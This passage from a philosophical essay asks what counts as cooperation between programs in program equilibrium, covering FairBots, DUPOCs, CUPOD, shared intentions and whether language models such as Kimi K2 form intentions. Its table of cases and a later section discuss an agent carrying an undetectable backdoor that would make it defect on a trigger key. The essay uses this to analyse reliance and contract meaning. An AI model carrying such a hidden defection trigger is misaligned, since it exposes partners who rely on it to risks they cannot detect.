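The owners may meet these conditions even if their programs don't. If Alice and Bob agree to submit programs built from the same template, they have a joint commitment, and the programs are their tools for carrying it out. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the theory of program equilibrium is framed from the owners' point of view and avoids the question of how the agent itself should reason. But if Alice and Bob submit two DUPOCs without having spoken, it's hard to find a shared activity between either the owners or the programs.

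Although common knowledge has infinitely many levels, two DUPOCs with limited budgets can get quite far towards it. Once there is a proof in S that DUPOC(k) plays C against its copy, a few more lines show that the copy's search succeeded, because DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof. Further levels can be proved in the same way, and any fixed number of them will fit into the budget for large enough k. DUPOC never searches for these further proofs and doesn't need them. However, it lacks the intention that the common knowledge is supposed to be about.

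One objection is that this view excludes too much. Biologists describe bacteria as cooperating, and game theorists say the same of two tit-for-tat programs. Shared intentions also don't prevent mistakes, since Bob may sincerely want to cooperate but submit a program with a bug. A defender can reply that Bratman is describing one kind of cooperation, as his title suggests, and needn't deny that bacteria cooperate in some other sense.

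It is harder to say whether language models meet the conditions. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, Kimi K2 wrote a plan in words before it wrote its program. This looks like an intention if an intention is a plan that guides what an agent does next, but it is not enough to establish one if intentions require understanding or consciousness.

### Five cases

The table applies the four views to five pairs of agents. The verdicts are inferences, not claims by any of the authors named above. In the third case, k is large enough for a proof to exist, but the programs have to act before they find it. In the last, Bob's network contains an undetectable backdoor that would make it defect if the key appeared in its input. The key never appears, and both his network and Alice's program play C.

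| Case | Both play C | Each can rely on the other | Real agents can carry it out | They act together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CooperateBots | Yes | Yes, if their owners read the code | Yes | No |
| Two FairBots with no limit on proofs | Only as a mathematical fact | An outsider can confirm it, but nobody can run them | No | No |
| Two DUPOCs that don't find their proof in time | As functions, yes; as running programs, no | No | No | No |
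| CUPOD facing DUPOC with the same budget | No, only CUPOD does | No | No | No |
| Agent with a backdoor that is never triggered | Yes | No | Yes | Not if Bob planted the backdoor |

The two CooperateBots do surprisingly well in the table for a pair that isn't in equilibrium, because the table records only whether real agents can carry out the cooperation. If it required a feasible equilibrium, which is what interests Daskalakis and his co-authors, the pair's third entry would be "no".

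CUPOD and DUPOC don't cooperate with each other on any of the four views, since DUPOC defects. The views may still differ on CUPOD considered alone. It plays C, so on the first view it has done its part. On the second, it has offered cooperation that its partner had no way to rely on.

The two DUPOCs count as cooperating only if we treat them as mathematical functions. An undiscovered proof does not count as cooperation between the machines under any of the four views.

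The views differ most on the backdoored agent. Alice gets 2, as she would from an honest partner, but she was exposed to a risk she couldn't detect. Whether she and Bob acted together depends on his commitment to the joint activity. He wasn't committed if he planted the backdoor so that he could defect when it suited him, but he may have been if his supplier planted it without telling him.

### Facts and words

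We can test whether two people disagree about the facts by asking what each would bet on. They might bet on what the agents will play, what the agents would play against other opponents, or how long a search will take. If they would accept all the same bets but still disagree about whether the agents cooperate, they probably disagree only about what "cooperate" means.

The disputes about the backdoored agent and the two FairBots can be of this kind. Both sides may accept that the backdoored agent played C, that the key would have made it defect, and that Alice couldn't have found this out. Everyone can also agree that PA proves the FairBots cooperate and that nobody can run them. The disagreement mostly disappears if people say which of the five claims they mean by "they cooperate".

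People who agree on every definition can still disagree about how large DUPOC's budget has to be, or whether a clever search could find the proof in an hour. If somebody ran two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer and both finished and played C, supporters of the feasibility view would have to change their verdict about those programs but not their definition. Whether Kimi K2 has intentions depends partly on facts and partly on what "intention" means, and philosophers don't agree on how to separate the two.

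Even a disagreement only about the meaning of "cooperation" can have practical consequences. Suppose Alice's contract with Bob requires him to supply an agent that "cooperates" with hers, and he supplies one with a backdoor. If the word refers only to what the agents actually do, Bob keeps the contract as long as nobody triggers the backdoor. If it means that Alice must be able to rely on his agent, he breaks it by delivering the agent. Alice has to decide whether to trust the agent before it acts, so she should insist on the second meaning.
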